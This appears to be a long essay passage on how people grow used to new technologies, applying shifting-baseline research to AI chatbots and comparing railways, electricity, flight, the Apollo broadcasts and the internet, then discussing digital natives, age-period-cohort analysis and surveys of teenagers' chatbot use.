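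Kahn (2011), in *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life*, cites a 1982 study by Evans, Jacobs and Frager, which found that people who live with air pollution for a long time become less likely to recognize it, even though it still harms their lungs. Kahn's other example, a noisy freeway that nearby residents eventually stop hearing, is less convincing, given Weinstein's interviews beside a new highway.

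### From shrinking fish stocks to growing capabilities

Fish stocks decline slowly, and nobody counted them properly until many had disappeared. The abilities of AI models, however, have mostly grown, often through named, dated releases, and researchers have documented them in detail. These differences limit how much of the concept of shifting baselines applies to technology.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal even when things are improving. Gao and colleagues report that the river at Harbin, in China, had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after a clean-up and restocking. The number of species nearly doubled from 2000 to 2020 but was still 15 below the 1970s count. When a capability is growing, a recent baseline makes the total gain look small. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a suggestion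 from the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. People who forget how many fish there used to be will ask for too little protection, whereas people who forget how poor chatbots used to be may expect too little change in the next few years. Environmental studies hardly touch this second mistake, and Soga and Gaston found few cases of younger people having the higher baseline.

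New models also arrive more visibly than a change in the climate. Moore and colleagues warn that their results concern average temperatures, and that people may be slower to normalize storms, floods and wildfires. A major AI release is perhaps more like a storm than a slightly warmer spring. But a release is conspicuous only to people who can tell what is new about it. Lovely, a freelance journalist writing in *Time*, described a widespread feeling in late 2024 that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Yet there had been real technical progress, including OpenAI's o1 model. In Papworth's terms, this looks more like change blindness than amnesia. People may have remembered what GPT-4 could do but asked questions it already answered well, so a better model gave them nothing new to notice.

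Good records make the biggest difference. Anyone can read what ChatGPT wrote in December 2022, provided somebody saved it, whereas nobody can now count the cod of 1900. Ignorance of a technology's recent past can usually be corrected, but people won't necessarily correct it. Britain has excellent bird records too, and many of the people Jones and colleagues questioned still got the past wrong. The specialists, whose work involved those records or others like them, showed almost no sign of the syndrome. If AI follows the same pattern, researchers who work with old test results will keep an accurate sense of how much the models have improved, and most users will not. Many people from both groups help decide how society responds to AI.

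The timescales don't carry over either. If expectations of chatbots changed at the same pace as expectations of weather, a user in December 2026 would compare the latest model with what computers could do between 2018 and 2024, and much of what it can do should still amaze her. Expectations of chatbots probably change faster, because she can use a chatbot twenty times a day but experiences the weather of a given week, such as the last week of March, only once a year.

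Generational amnesia might seem irrelevant to a product that is only four years old. But what matters is experience, not age as such, and some of the fisheries studies compare people by their years at sea rather than by their date of birth. Pew's figures imply that more than half of the US adults who had used ChatGPT by 2026 started after the 2023 survey. Many of them never saw the version that got school arithmetic wrong, and to them a chatbot that can do sums is just what a chatbot is. (Growing up with a technology raises further questions, which go beyond how long someone has used it.)

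Personal amnesia could plausibly explain some of what longer-standing users say, but this needs testing. A researcher could show people who used ChatGPT in early 2023 a set of arithmetic and history questions and ask how many it would have answered correctly then. ChatGPT's saved answers from that time would be the independent record that Papworth and colleagues require. If early users thought the old model was as accurate as today's, that would suggest personal amnesia. If they remembered its mistakes and only newcomers overrated it, that would suggest generational amnesia.

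### What a growing technology displaces

The concept applies most directly to things that decline while a technology improves. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare the loss of privacy to the decline of cod stocks. Their example is Microsoft's discovery that state-backed hackers were using its AI tools. Microsoft could only know this by monitoring its users, but some people objected to calling it spying because, they said, everyone expects a cloud company to watch what its customers do. Schneier and Raghavan reply that everyone expects it only because each generation gets used to the amount of surveillance it grew up with. In the United States, surveillance that lowers people's expectations may also reduce the legal protection they can claim, since the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to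 what people can reasonably expect.

They offer no measurements of how expectations have changed, so they are arguing by analogy, but the analogy is a good one. As in the fisheries, the loss is gradual and hard to count, and the people who remember things differently are getting older. Similar losses may be under way with AI. A company can say exactly how much better its latest model is at writing essays, but few schools could say how well their pupils wrote without help five years ago.

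An emerging technology may have no older standard to forget. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that without a mature standard, whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline. A regulator trying to work out what normal caution looks like for a powerful AI system has no earlier period to go back to, whereas a fisheries manager can at least try to reconstruct the stocks of 1900.

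Choosing an older baseline also means judging what was worth keeping. Alleway and colleagues warn that people can imagine a pristine past that never existed, and that colonizers used such images of untouched nature to justify taking land from the Indigenous people who had long looked after it. Nostalgia can also distort the history of technology, though more mildly. Schneier and Raghavan write that people historically controlled their own computers and ran software that did not depend on a network. One of their readers pointed out that before every desk had a computer, people dialled in to a large shared machine over a telephone line. The essay's baseline, the private desktop computer, was therefore fairly recent itself.

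## How railways, electricity, flight and the internet became ordinary

Moore and colleagues could use tweets to measure how quickly people stopped remarking on the weather. No comparable record survives from the 1830s, so historians of technology rely mostly on diaries, newspapers and ticket sales, which over-represent people with the leisure to write and the money to travel. These sources still give some idea of how long wonder and fear lasted, and of whether the dangers shrank or people merely stopped talking about them.

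### Railways

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on 15 September 1830. Fyfe explains in *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* that earlier lines had carried passengers and used steam engines, but that this was the first modern railway, with locomotives doing all the pulling between two major industrial cities. The trains ran at up to 25 miles an hour.

Early railway passengers disagreed about what the ride was like. Weber State University's *Industrialized Consciousness* reprints several of their accounts. Thomas Creevey, a member of parliament who took a five-mile trip before the line opened, could not stop thinking that the slightest accident would kill everyone, and came away with a headache. The actress Fanny Kemble, who rode in August 1830, closed her eyes and enjoyed the sensation of flying. She felt perfectly safe and thought she could have read or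 written.

On the opening day the locomotive *Rocket* ran over William Huskisson, a member of parliament for Liverpool, who had climbed down from his carriage during a stop for water. He died that evening. The railway still opened to the public the next morning and carried 6,104 passengers in its first week. A coroner's jury called the death accidental and cleared the company. The directors had planned mainly for freight, but within five years the line carried half a million people a year, and by mid-century Britain had over 6,000 miles of railway.

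Some of the best-known stories about early railway panic are unreliable. In one, people feared that a woman's uterus would fly out of her body at 50 miles an hour. Mental Floss takes this from a modern interview with an anthropologist, not from a nineteenth-century document. Few American passenger trains ran much above 30 miles an hour for most of the nineteenth century, according to a correction in American Heritage's *Going Like Thirty* (2024). In another story, Bavarian doctors warned in 1835 that fast travel would cause a brain disease, but nobody has produced their report.

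People did make claims of this kind at the time, though not always seriously. In May 1839 the *Derbyshire Courier* announced a "new disease" that would in time ruin the minds of railway travellers. The item, reproduced in Jack the Ripper Tour's *Railway Mania*, cited an elderly-sounding gentleman "of great experience in the old way of travelling" who offered to bet on it, so it was probably a joke at his expense. In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), the historian Carolyn Marvin describes a similar habit among electrical engineers later in the century. They swapped stories about the ignorance of ordinary people, which helped to mark the tellers out as experts.

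The better-documented opposition was about property and work. Landowners and farm labourers fought the surveyors of the Liverpool and Manchester line, and one crowd smashed a surveyor's instrument with rocks. The surveyors returned by moonlight and had guns fired in the distance as a decoy. These opponents understood the railway well enough, since it did cut through estates and put coachmen out of business.

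#### Learning to be bored

In the 1970s the historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch argued that passengers had to learn how to look out of a train (summarized in Caletrío's 2013 review *The Railway Journey*). Stagecoach travellers were used to studying nearby objects, but on a train these rushed past and tired their eyes, and the landscape seemed to dissolve. In time they learned to look at the distant view as a moving panorama. They also took up reading, which also spared them the awkwardness of sitting in silence with strangers.

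The accounts that Weber State University reprints fit this sequence. In 1837 Victor Hugo described flowers beside the track as streaks of red and white. In 1843 Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote that the towns between Philadelphia and New York made no distinct impression on him, and recommended a French novel for the journey. By 1860 a French medical congress was calling reading on trains a necessity. These are the reactions of a few writers and doctors, and Caletrío finds parts of Schivelbusch's book too general for their evidence.

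Wonder also began at different times in different places. In the same year that Emerson reached for a novel, the poet Heinrich Heine wrote that the railways had killed space. The Smart Set's *Adventure and Pain* explains that lines from Paris to Rouen and Orléans had just opened, and that Heine imagined he could smell Germany's linden trees. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, speakers at a Baltimore dinner in 1857 still marvelled at having travelled over 1,000 miles in a few days, though guests at a railway celebration were probably expected to say so. Meanwhile, long journeys were becoming part of working life. Schivelbusch's *Railroad Space and Railroad Time* quotes a contemporary who found it "not now unusual" to live 15 to 20 miles from work.

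#### Fear that grew with the network

People still feared railways after the wonder faded. Jones-Imhotep argues in *The Dangers of Systems* that people had thought of accidents as freak events, but by the 1860s expected them from a large system of imperfect materials and fallible workers. Doctors began to diagnose "railway spine" in passengers who survived a crash without visible injury but later fell ill. Systematic medical thinking about psychological trauma arguably began with this diagnosis, according to *The Railway Accident* (Harrington, 2007).

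The best-known sufferer was Charles Dickens, who was on the train that derailed at Staplehurst in June 1865, killing ten people. Workmen had removed two sections of rail from a viaduct. According to an account reprinted in Weber State University's *The Modern Accident*, a man with a red flag should have stood 1,000 yards up the line, but the foreman had posted him 554 yards away. The driver saw the flag too late to stop, and the guard did not use the more powerful brakes on the leading carriages. Dickens was calm enough at the time to climb back into his carriage for a manuscript, but a companion on his later reading tours recalled that he writhed with nerves whenever an express gathered speed.

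Better procedures and equipment eventually made train travel much safer. Telegraph messages let signalmen keep trains apart, and shared clock time made timetables workable across long distances. Most British railways were running to London time by about 1850, and American railways introduced standard time zones on 18 November 1883. But Parliament left many safety measures to the companies until 1889. In June that year, part of an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind. Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway* puts the toll at 80 dead and 260 injured. Within months a new law required passenger lines to have automatic brakes and a signalling system that allowed only one train at a time on each section of track. In 1901 no passengers died in train accidents in the United Kingdom.

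Passengers therefore had good reason to relax, but railway workers had much less. Hundreds of workers still died each year in Britain, and nearly 2,000 had died in the United States in the year to June 1889, many while coupling wagons by hand. By then some Americans found crashes entertaining. In September 1896 about 40,000 people gathered near Waco, Texas, to watch a staged collision between two locomotives. The boilers exploded and killed at least two spectators, but showmen went on staging wrecks at fairs until the 1930s.

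Hektoen International reports that the diagnosis of railway spine had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century, when doctors turned to shell shock and Freudian theories. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because passengers may have become less frightened or doctors may have given the same distress another name.

### Electricity

Most people first saw electric light as a show. World's fairs lit their whole grounds with it, and in 1909 New York marked the Hudson-Fulton Celebration with electrical displays advertised as "fireless fireworks". The historian David Nye calls the feeling these displays produced the technological sublime, the awe people feel before a powerful machine or an enormous structure. The Frailest Thing's *American Technological Sublime* traces the concept back to the historian Perry Miller. First Things' *Technological Sublime* quotes Nye comparing the steam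 locomotive with the Saturn rocket, both of which shook the ground, and noting that a large crowd heightens the emotion.

Nye also argues that this kind of awe fades, and that people need something new to feel it again. A railway that amazed people in 1835 hardly did so in 1870. The adaptation-level model predicts much the same, but Nye adds the crowd as a factor. A household cannot reproduce the effect of a million lamps and a hundred thousand onlookers, so electric light may have lost much of its grandeur simply because people began using it at home.

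People both admired and feared electricity. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous overhead wires. Ten months later New York State used electricity to execute a prisoner for the first time. *The Art of Killing by Electricity* (Martschukat, 2002) studies the electric chair as part of the same culture of awe, in which a writer for *Scientific American* described new inventions as a "gigantic tidal wave". After electricians wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife left the switches to the staff because they were afraid of a shock. Alan Trachtenberg finds that mechanization in general often made the same people both hopeful and gloomy, and that bewilderment and fear lay beneath the public celebrations.

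Some worries were about social change rather than physical injury. Marvin describes people who feared that the telephone would let strangers into the home and let daughters talk to suitors without their parents' knowledge. Technical improvements such as better insulation could not prevent this, and in a sense it did happen, but later generations mostly stopped regarding it as a harm.

Insurance companies had a reason to act against electrical shocks and fires, because they had to pay for burnt buildings. They supported the testing of electrical equipment from 1894, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on a National Electrical Code for wiring. In 1907 only 8% of American homes had electricity, but the share rose to 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1930. Most Americans therefore got electricity after the worst of the early wiring had gone out of use, and had reason to be less nervous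 than the Harrisons.

The national figures don't show the gap between town and country. In 1930 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line, while a city family might have had electric light for a generation. Around that time, a Tennessee farmer said that the greatest thing on earth was to have the love of God in your heart, and the next greatest was to have electricity in your home. His gratitude suggests that wonder depended on usefulness as well as spectacle, since someone who had spent years hauling water and cleaning oil lamps knew what a pump and a light bulb were worth.

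Electricity's other main danger was the coal smoke from power stations, which moved further from the people who used the power as transmission lines grew longer. Customers came to see electricity as a clean alternative to coal and steam, although much of it came from burning coal. A family that replaced its coal stove with an electric one did have cleaner air in the kitchen, but the people who lived beside the power station breathed the smoke.

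### Flight

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but few people saw an aeroplane until they gave public demonstrations in 1908. In *The Winged Gospel* (1983), the historian Joseph Corn quotes a minister who watched a flight over Chicago in 1910 and said he had never seen such wonder on the faces of a crowd. Many Americans expected aeroplanes to bring peace, equality and better health, with a fervour that Corn compares to religion. They also expected to own one, and as late as the 1940s magazines and manufacturers promised a family aeroplane in every garage.

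The family aeroplane never came, and Corn dates the end of the enthusiasm to about 1950. People who had hoped to be pilots became passengers. Flight therefore lost its glamour partly because people were disappointed at not getting what they expected, which is different from getting used to something they had.

Many people were afraid to fly, and the industry tried to reduce that fear. Corn shows that manufacturers in the late 1920s and 1930s hired women to demonstrate and sell aeroplanes, on the insulting assumption that customers would think flying was easy if a woman could do it. In 1930 an airline began employing nurses as cabin attendants, partly to reassure passengers. Still, American airlines carried only about 1.2 million passengers in 1938, fewer than one for every hundred people in the country, and the share of American adults who had ever flown did not reach half until about 1971.

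Reassuring passengers would have been dishonest if flying had not become safer. The federal government began licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft under a 1926 law. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and Congress responded by creating a new aviation agency and funding better air traffic control. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated that airlines around the world had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a risk about 39 times lower. Of the four technologies, commercial flight has the best evidence that the danger shrank. Even so, fear can return quickly, as it did for many people after the attacks of September 2001, according to American Heritage.

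### The Moon landings on television

Spaceflight lost attention much faster than any of these technologies. CBS, one of the three television networks that dominated American broadcasting in 1969, stayed on the air for 32 hours straight around the first Moon landing. *Televising the Space Age* (Hogan, 2005) lists CBS's special coverage of every mission, along with ratings the network gathered in 1972. The ratings are the percentage of homes watching any of the three networks, apparently at launch.

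| Mission | Launch | CBS special coverage | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | Wednesday, July 1969 | 60 h 15 min | 30.6 |
| Apollo 12 | Friday, November 1969 | 24 h 9 min | 18.2 |
| Apollo 13 | Saturday, April 1970 | 18 h 24 min | 26.8 |
| Apollo 14 | Sunday, January 1971 | 18 h 31 min | 25.6 |
| Apollo 15 | Monday, July 1971 | 23 h 27 min | 17.4 |
| Apollo 16 | Sunday, April 1972 | 13 h 25 min | 23.4 (partial data) |
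| Apollo 17 | Thursday, December 1972 | 8 h 39 min | – |

Coverage fell by 60% between the first Moon landing and the second, four months later. This was partly because an Apollo 12 astronaut accidentally pointed the television camera at the Sun and ruined it, so CBS had to fill its moonwalk broadcasts with two men in spacesuits in a hangar on Long Island. But the decline continued even as the pictures improved. Distillations' *Waning Interest* (2016) points out that the last missions sent back excellent colour footage that few people saw. NASA scheduled moonwalks for the evening, when most Americans watched television, but the networks still cut their coverage short.

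Audiences seem to have lost interest less steadily than broadcasters did. More people are at home at weekends, so the fairest comparison is between launches on weekday mornings. Apollo 11 had a rating of 30.6, Apollo 12 had 18.2 and Apollo 15 had 17.4, which looks like one large drop followed by a plateau. Weekend launches from 1970 to 1972 also drew audiences similar to one another. Over the same period CBS cut its coverage by more than half. In September 1972 Richard Salant, the president of CBS News, wrote in a memo, "I do not think that Apollos are any longer prime news". He proposed to interrupt a hospital drama five minutes before the launch of Apollo 17 and return to it once the rocket was out of sight.

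Salant had held this view since at least May 1966, three years before anyone walked on the Moon, when he told local stations that CBS would not dwell on routine missions. Audience figures partly supported his view. When John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, 3.5 times as many homes as usual had the television on at launch. For the last three flights of the Gemini programme, in 1966, the number was slightly below normal. It rose to about three times normal for Apollo 8, the first flight to the Moon, although that launch was early on a Saturday, when few people would otherwise have been watching. A new and stronger stimulus seems to have revived the response, as in experiments on habituation.

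Boredom is only one explanation for the decline. Americans had wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and in July 1969 they did. Funding for the space programme was already falling in 1967, according to Scientific American. Historian Harlen Makemson, quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Little interest in sequels* (2015), says that more than half of Americans thought the programme was not worth its cost, a share that had hardly changed since the mid-1960s. Many viewers of Apollo 11 may have enjoyed the event without ever caring much about space exploration.

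Spaceflight was still dangerous. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad, and no journalists attended because they considered the test too mundane. On the evening of 13 April 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 made a television broadcast that none of the three networks carried, according to Astronomy (2020). Later that night an oxygen tank exploded. Within days more than 40 million Americans were watching the crew return to Earth.

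The public could therefore still respond to danger once it became obvious, which counts against the idea that repetition had desensitized it. Viewers could not have learned from the missed broadcast that the tank was faulty, so their boredom did no harm, but the engineers did need to stay alert.

### The internet

In 1969 researchers linked the first computers of the network that became the internet, and in 1991 the World Wide Web opened to the public. *The Web at 25 in the U.S.* (2014), by Susannah Fox and Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center, reports that 14% of American adults were online in 1995 and 42% had never heard of the internet. By 2000 about half were using it.

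Early fears about the internet were mostly about pornography and loneliness. In July 1995 *Time* put "cyberporn" on its cover, relying on a study that other researchers soon discredited. Congress passed a law against indecent material online in February 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in 1997. The fear of loneliness had somewhat better evidence. Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers and internet connections to families in Pittsburgh and followed 169 people through their first year or two online. In *Internet Paradox* (1998) they reported that those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) followed up with many of the same people and found that most of these effects had disappeared.

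This is a rare case in which researchers measured a feared harm twice as a technology became familiar. The families seem to have coped, because their reported loneliness had faded and not just the talk about it. The loneliness may have faded because the families learned to use the internet better, or because the internet improved as more of their friends and relatives joined. The first study had no comparison group without the internet, so something else may have caused the original effect.

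Permanent connections helped greatly to make the internet ordinary. A user in 1996 had to dial in, wait and often keep the telephone line busy, which made going online a distinct event. Broadband, wireless networks and smartphones removed that step. According to Fox and Rainie, the share of users who said the internet would be very hard to give up rose from 38% in 2006 to 53% in 2014. But in a later Pew report, *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good for Society* (2018), Aaron Smith and Kenneth Olmstead found that the share who thought it mostly good for society had fallen from 76% to 70% in four years, although 88% still thought it good for them personally.

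Unlike railways and airlines, the internet probably became more dangerous in at least one respect as it became routine. Americans reported losses of about $18 million to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2001 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Part of the increase reflects better reporting, since the centre opened only in 2000, and many more people now keep their money where online thieves can reach it. But a roughly 900-fold rise is too large for these changes alone to explain. People still discuss online fraud, but they have largely stopped arguing about whether ordinary people should be online at all.

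### Has normalization sped up?

People adopted the internet much faster than electricity or flight, though how much faster depends on when one starts the clock.

| Technology | Starting point | Half of Americans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | 1882, Edison's power station in New York | About 1925 | 43 |
| Flight | 1903, the Wrights' first flight | About 1971 | 68 |
| Internet | 1969, first network link | 2000 | 31 |
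| Internet | 1991, public World Wide Web | 2000 | 9 |

The figures also count different things. Half of homes had electricity, half of adults had flown at least once, and half of adults used the internet. The internet also built on earlier technologies. Electric companies had to run a wire to each house, whereas early internet users already had electricity and a telephone line. ChatGPT had an even easier start because people could open it on devices they already owned. In *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025), Nye considers the comparison complicated enough to fill another book.

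Faster adoption does not mean that each person gets used to a technology faster. To show that people now adapt faster, a researcher would need to measure how long a technology kept impressing people after they first used it, in both 1840 and 2000, and nobody has such data. The few clues suggest that people could adapt quickly long ago. Kemble thought on her first train trip that she could have read a book, and Emerson wanted a novel to read within about a decade of the first American passenger lines. The Tennessee farmer was amazed by electricity some 50 years after Edison's power station opened because it had taken that long to reach people like him.

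A society may seem to have normalized electricity slowly when people actually got it at different times and each grew used to it at an ordinary pace. The internet reached half of American adults within a few years, so their surprise began and ended at roughly the same time. This would make normalization look faster even if no individual adjusted more quickly. The Moon landings are an extreme case because television showed them to almost everyone at once, so the wonder could fade everywhere at the same time. They were also easier to tire of, since viewers had nothing to use afterwards.

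Faster adoption leaves less time to make a technology safe before most people depend on it. Americans had a national wiring code when fewer than one home in ten had electricity, and federal aviation rules when hardly anyone flew. British railways had carried huge numbers of passengers for decades before Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory, 59 years after Huskisson's death. About half of American adults were already online in the year the FBI opened its centre for reporting internet crime.

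## Growing up with a technology: generational normalization

The people who rode the first trains and bought the first modems had to get used to them, but their grandchildren were born into a world that already had trains and the internet. According to a popular idea, people accept for life whatever existed in their childhood as part of the natural order, and see only later arrivals as technology. If so, a society can normalize a technology without anyone adjusting to it, as people who remember life without it die and others are born.

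### Kay, Adams and the natural order of things

The best-known slogan for this idea comes from the computer scientist Alan Kay, who described technology as "anything that isn't around when you're born" in a lecture at UCLA on 10 January 1996. That lecture, cited in *The Information-Age Mindset* (Frand 2000), seems to be the earliest firmly dated source for the saying. Rowan Simpson, who has collected several variants, notes that Wikiquote traces it to a Hong Kong press conference in the late 1980s but gives no supporting detail.

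Frand, who ran computing at UCLA's management school, changed Kay's rule when he restated it. By his version, something is technology to you if you can remember using your first one. A woman born on a Tennessee farm in 1900, 18 years after Edison's power station opened in New York, might not have switched on an electric lamp until she was 30. Electricity is technology to her by Frand's rule but not by Kay's, because it existed before she was born. Frand's rule fits the history better, but one of his own examples conflicts with it. He lists television among the things that people his age don't regard as technology, then admits in a note that he remembers his family getting its first set when he was 13.

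Danny Hillis, who once worked with Kay, instead defined technology in the 1990s as everything that doesn't work yet, as Kevin Kelly reports in The Technium's *Everything That Doesn't Work Yet*. On this view, a person's age hardly matters. People stop noticing electric motors because the motors run silently inside their appliances, and a grandmother will stop thinking of her mobile phone as technology once it stops giving her trouble.

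The novelist Douglas Adams (1999) turned the idea into three rules in *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love the Internet*, written for the *Sunday Times* of 29 August in answer to a journalist who had told him the internet was a silly fad. The first rule is that "everything that's already in the world when you're born is just normal". The second is that anything invented between then and your thirtieth birthday is exciting and might make you a career. The third is that anything invented later threatens civilization, until it has been around for about ten years and turns out to be all right. Adams, unlike Kay, thought that older people come round in the end. A better-known version of the rules, in the posthumous collection *The Salmon of Doubt*, puts the ages at 15 and 35.

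Adams was joking, but Pew's figures on AI allow a rough check of his rules. By those rules, adults under 30 should be the most excited, yet their concern grew between 2023 and 2026. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, which is closer to what he predicted, though it took three years rather than ten. The figures can't test his rule about childhood, because every adult in the 2026 survey was about 14 or older when ChatGPT came out.

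### Digital natives

The idea reached schools under the name "digital natives." Prensky (2001) argued in *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* that students who had grown up with computers, video games and mobile phones were "native speakers" of a digital language. Their teachers, he wrote, had learned it late and kept an "accent," such as printing out their emails or telephoning to ask whether an email had arrived. Prensky, who designed educational games, thought schools should teach through games and at a much faster pace.

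People who talk about digital natives may mean that the young are more skilled with technology, that they think differently because of it, or that they find it unremarkable. Prensky confidently asserted the first two. He wrote that today's students "think and process information fundamentally differently from their predecessors" and that their brains had very likely changed physically. His article relied mostly on anecdotes and on estimates of how students spent their time, such as over 10,000 hours playing video games and fewer than 5,000 reading by the end of college.

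In *The 'digital natives' debate*, Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008) reviewed the evidence and found little support for either claim. In one survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, almost all used word processors and email, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. In two Australian studies, similar minorities kept a blog, used social networks or downloaded podcasts. Researchers who watched pupils search the web saw them make hasty choices and give up when an answer did not appear at once. As for thinking, Bennett and colleagues pointed out that earlier generations also multitasked, such as by doing homework in front of the television, and that people change how they learn to suit the task. They suspected that young people differed as much from one another as from their elders.

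Paul Kirschner and Pedro De Bruyckere reached a harsher verdict in their 2017 review. De Bruyckere (2019) summarizes it in *Myth-busting*, writing that digital natives who are skilled with information do not exist and that age is unrelated to knowledge of the internet. Income and education predict skill better. *Digital natives* (2009) is less absolute. It found, in a nationally representative British survey, that generation helped predict advanced internet use, but that experience, gender and education sometimes mattered more, and that adults could become "natives" by practising.

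Parents still ask their children for help with devices, but De Bruyckere distinguishes operating a device from using what appears on its screen. Young children can be very quick at working out what a device does, and in one study preschoolers did better at this than graduate students. But students in 12 American states, from middle school to college, struggled at every level when researchers asked them to judge online claims and sources. A parent who sees a child fix the tablet in seconds may assume that the child also knows which websites to believe.

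### Whether natives find it unremarkable

Both reviews leave open whether people who grew up with computers find them unremarkable. Bennett and colleagues mention Frand's claim that young people no longer think of computers as technology, but the surveys they cite measured ownership, use and skill. Someone can use a thing badly and still find it ordinary, as most people do with the settings on a washing machine.

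Frand's own evidence is what he noticed as a teacher. When a new device came out, he wrote, younger people's reaction was "What took so long?" rather than "Wow!" In the late 1980s he told a student that encyclopaedias would soon come on a disk, and she asked in surprise whether she could then just cut and paste. About ten years later another student asked why he should rewrite what he had found on a website when he could hand in the link. The later student took the web for granted and was puzzled by the assignment instead. Frand admits that his generalizations are broad.

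Research on shifting baselines gives some indirect support for generational normalization, since older people usually remember a richer natural environment than younger people do. However, those studies measure knowledge of the past, and a person can know that her grandparents had no telephone without finding her own telephone remarkable. People can also become bored with a technology they did not grow up with, as early railway passengers did.

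A better test would hold experience constant. Suppose one person started using chatbots at 10 and another at 40, and both have used them daily for four years. If childhood has a special influence, a new model should impress the 14-year-old less than the 44-year-old. But this result would still be ambiguous, because teenagers may be harder to impress whatever they grew up with.

### Age, period and cohort

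Researchers who compare generations have to separate three influences. An age effect comes from how old people are, a period effect from what is happening to everyone at the time, and a cohort effect from when people were born. The table below uses an imaginary survey in which people rate how remarkable they find chatbots, from 0 to 100. In 2026 the average rating is 40 among 20-year-olds and 70 among 50-year-olds. Each row gives a possible reason for these results and what it implies for a second survey 30 years later.

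| Reason for the gap | Age 20, 2026 | Age 50, 2026 | Age 20, 2056 | Age 50, 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: people gain a point with each year of life | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Cohort: each later year of birth lowers the score by a point | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Age and period: people gain a point with each year of life, but everyone loses a point each calendar year | 40 | 70 | 10 | 40 |

The 2026 survey alone can't distinguish between the rows, because everyone born in 2006 is 20 and everyone born in 1976 is 50, so age and cohort match exactly. If the gap is due to age, today's 20-year-olds will find chatbots as remarkable by the time they are 50 as their parents do now. If it's due to cohort, they never will, and the older view will disappear as older people die.

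The second survey can rule out an explanation based on age alone, but the other two rows still give identical numbers, and further surveys would not separate them. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, explains that age always equals the current year minus the year of birth, so a researcher can add a steady trend to one effect and cancel it with the others. Bell argues that no statistical method can solve this from the data alone, and that methods that appear to do so contain hidden assumptions. If a researcher has good outside reasons to fix one of the three trends, the other two follow. Sudden changes are also easier to detect than steady ones. A jump at every age just after November 2022 would point to ChatGPT's release, whatever the long-run trends.

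Good data can still correct first impressions of a generation. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* used nearly 60 years of US census surveys to check whether Millennials, people born between 1981 and 1996, were less likely than earlier generations to marry or to move house. After allowing for age, period, education and other factors, they did seem less likely to marry, but the difference in moving house vanished. Pew's method treats generations and years as separate groups rather than as trends, an assumption that Pew concedes may not always hold. Pew recommends at least 50 years of data for such an analysis, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

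Most of the 13-point rise in concern among adults under 30 must have come from people who were in the group throughout and changed their minds. The group spans twelve birth years, ages 18 to 29. Between 2023 and 2026, the three oldest birth years left and three new ones entered, replacing about a quarter of the group. For this turnover alone to account for the rise, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, which is hardly believable. Something probably happened in those years that worried young adults more than older ones, much as a war, in Bell's example, raises the death rate mostly among young men.

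### Teenagers and chatbots

Surveys of teenagers come closer to the generation that Kay and Adams had in mind, but today's teenagers are still too old. A 15-year-old in 2025 was about 12 when ChatGPT came out and may well remember her first conversation with it. By Kay's definition, chatbots of this kind count as technology for every teenager alive, and the first children for whom they don't were turning four at the end of 2026.

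In a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, summarized in HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. Among adults, about half used chatbots and 24% used them daily. The gap looks too small to support the idea that teenagers are a separate group of "digital natives". Pew Research Center also reported in February 2026 that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and that 12% had got emotional support from them.

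Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that most teenagers had used AI companions and about half did so regularly. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the organization surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, and that 72% had used companions. The questionnaire defined these as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. The definition included apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI and Replika, and general chatbots that teenagers used in the same way.

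That 72% may be too high. Robb, one of the researchers behind the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT, despite the definition in the question. The figure is also higher than the 64% who told Pew that they used chatbots at all, although Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever tried a companion. If Robb is right, some teenagers distinguish between tools and companions differently from adult researchers.

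Regular use has not stopped teenagers from judging AI. In a Pew survey reported by McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 36% of teenagers expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years and 15% for the worse, but 26% expected a negative effect on society. Among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least sometimes.

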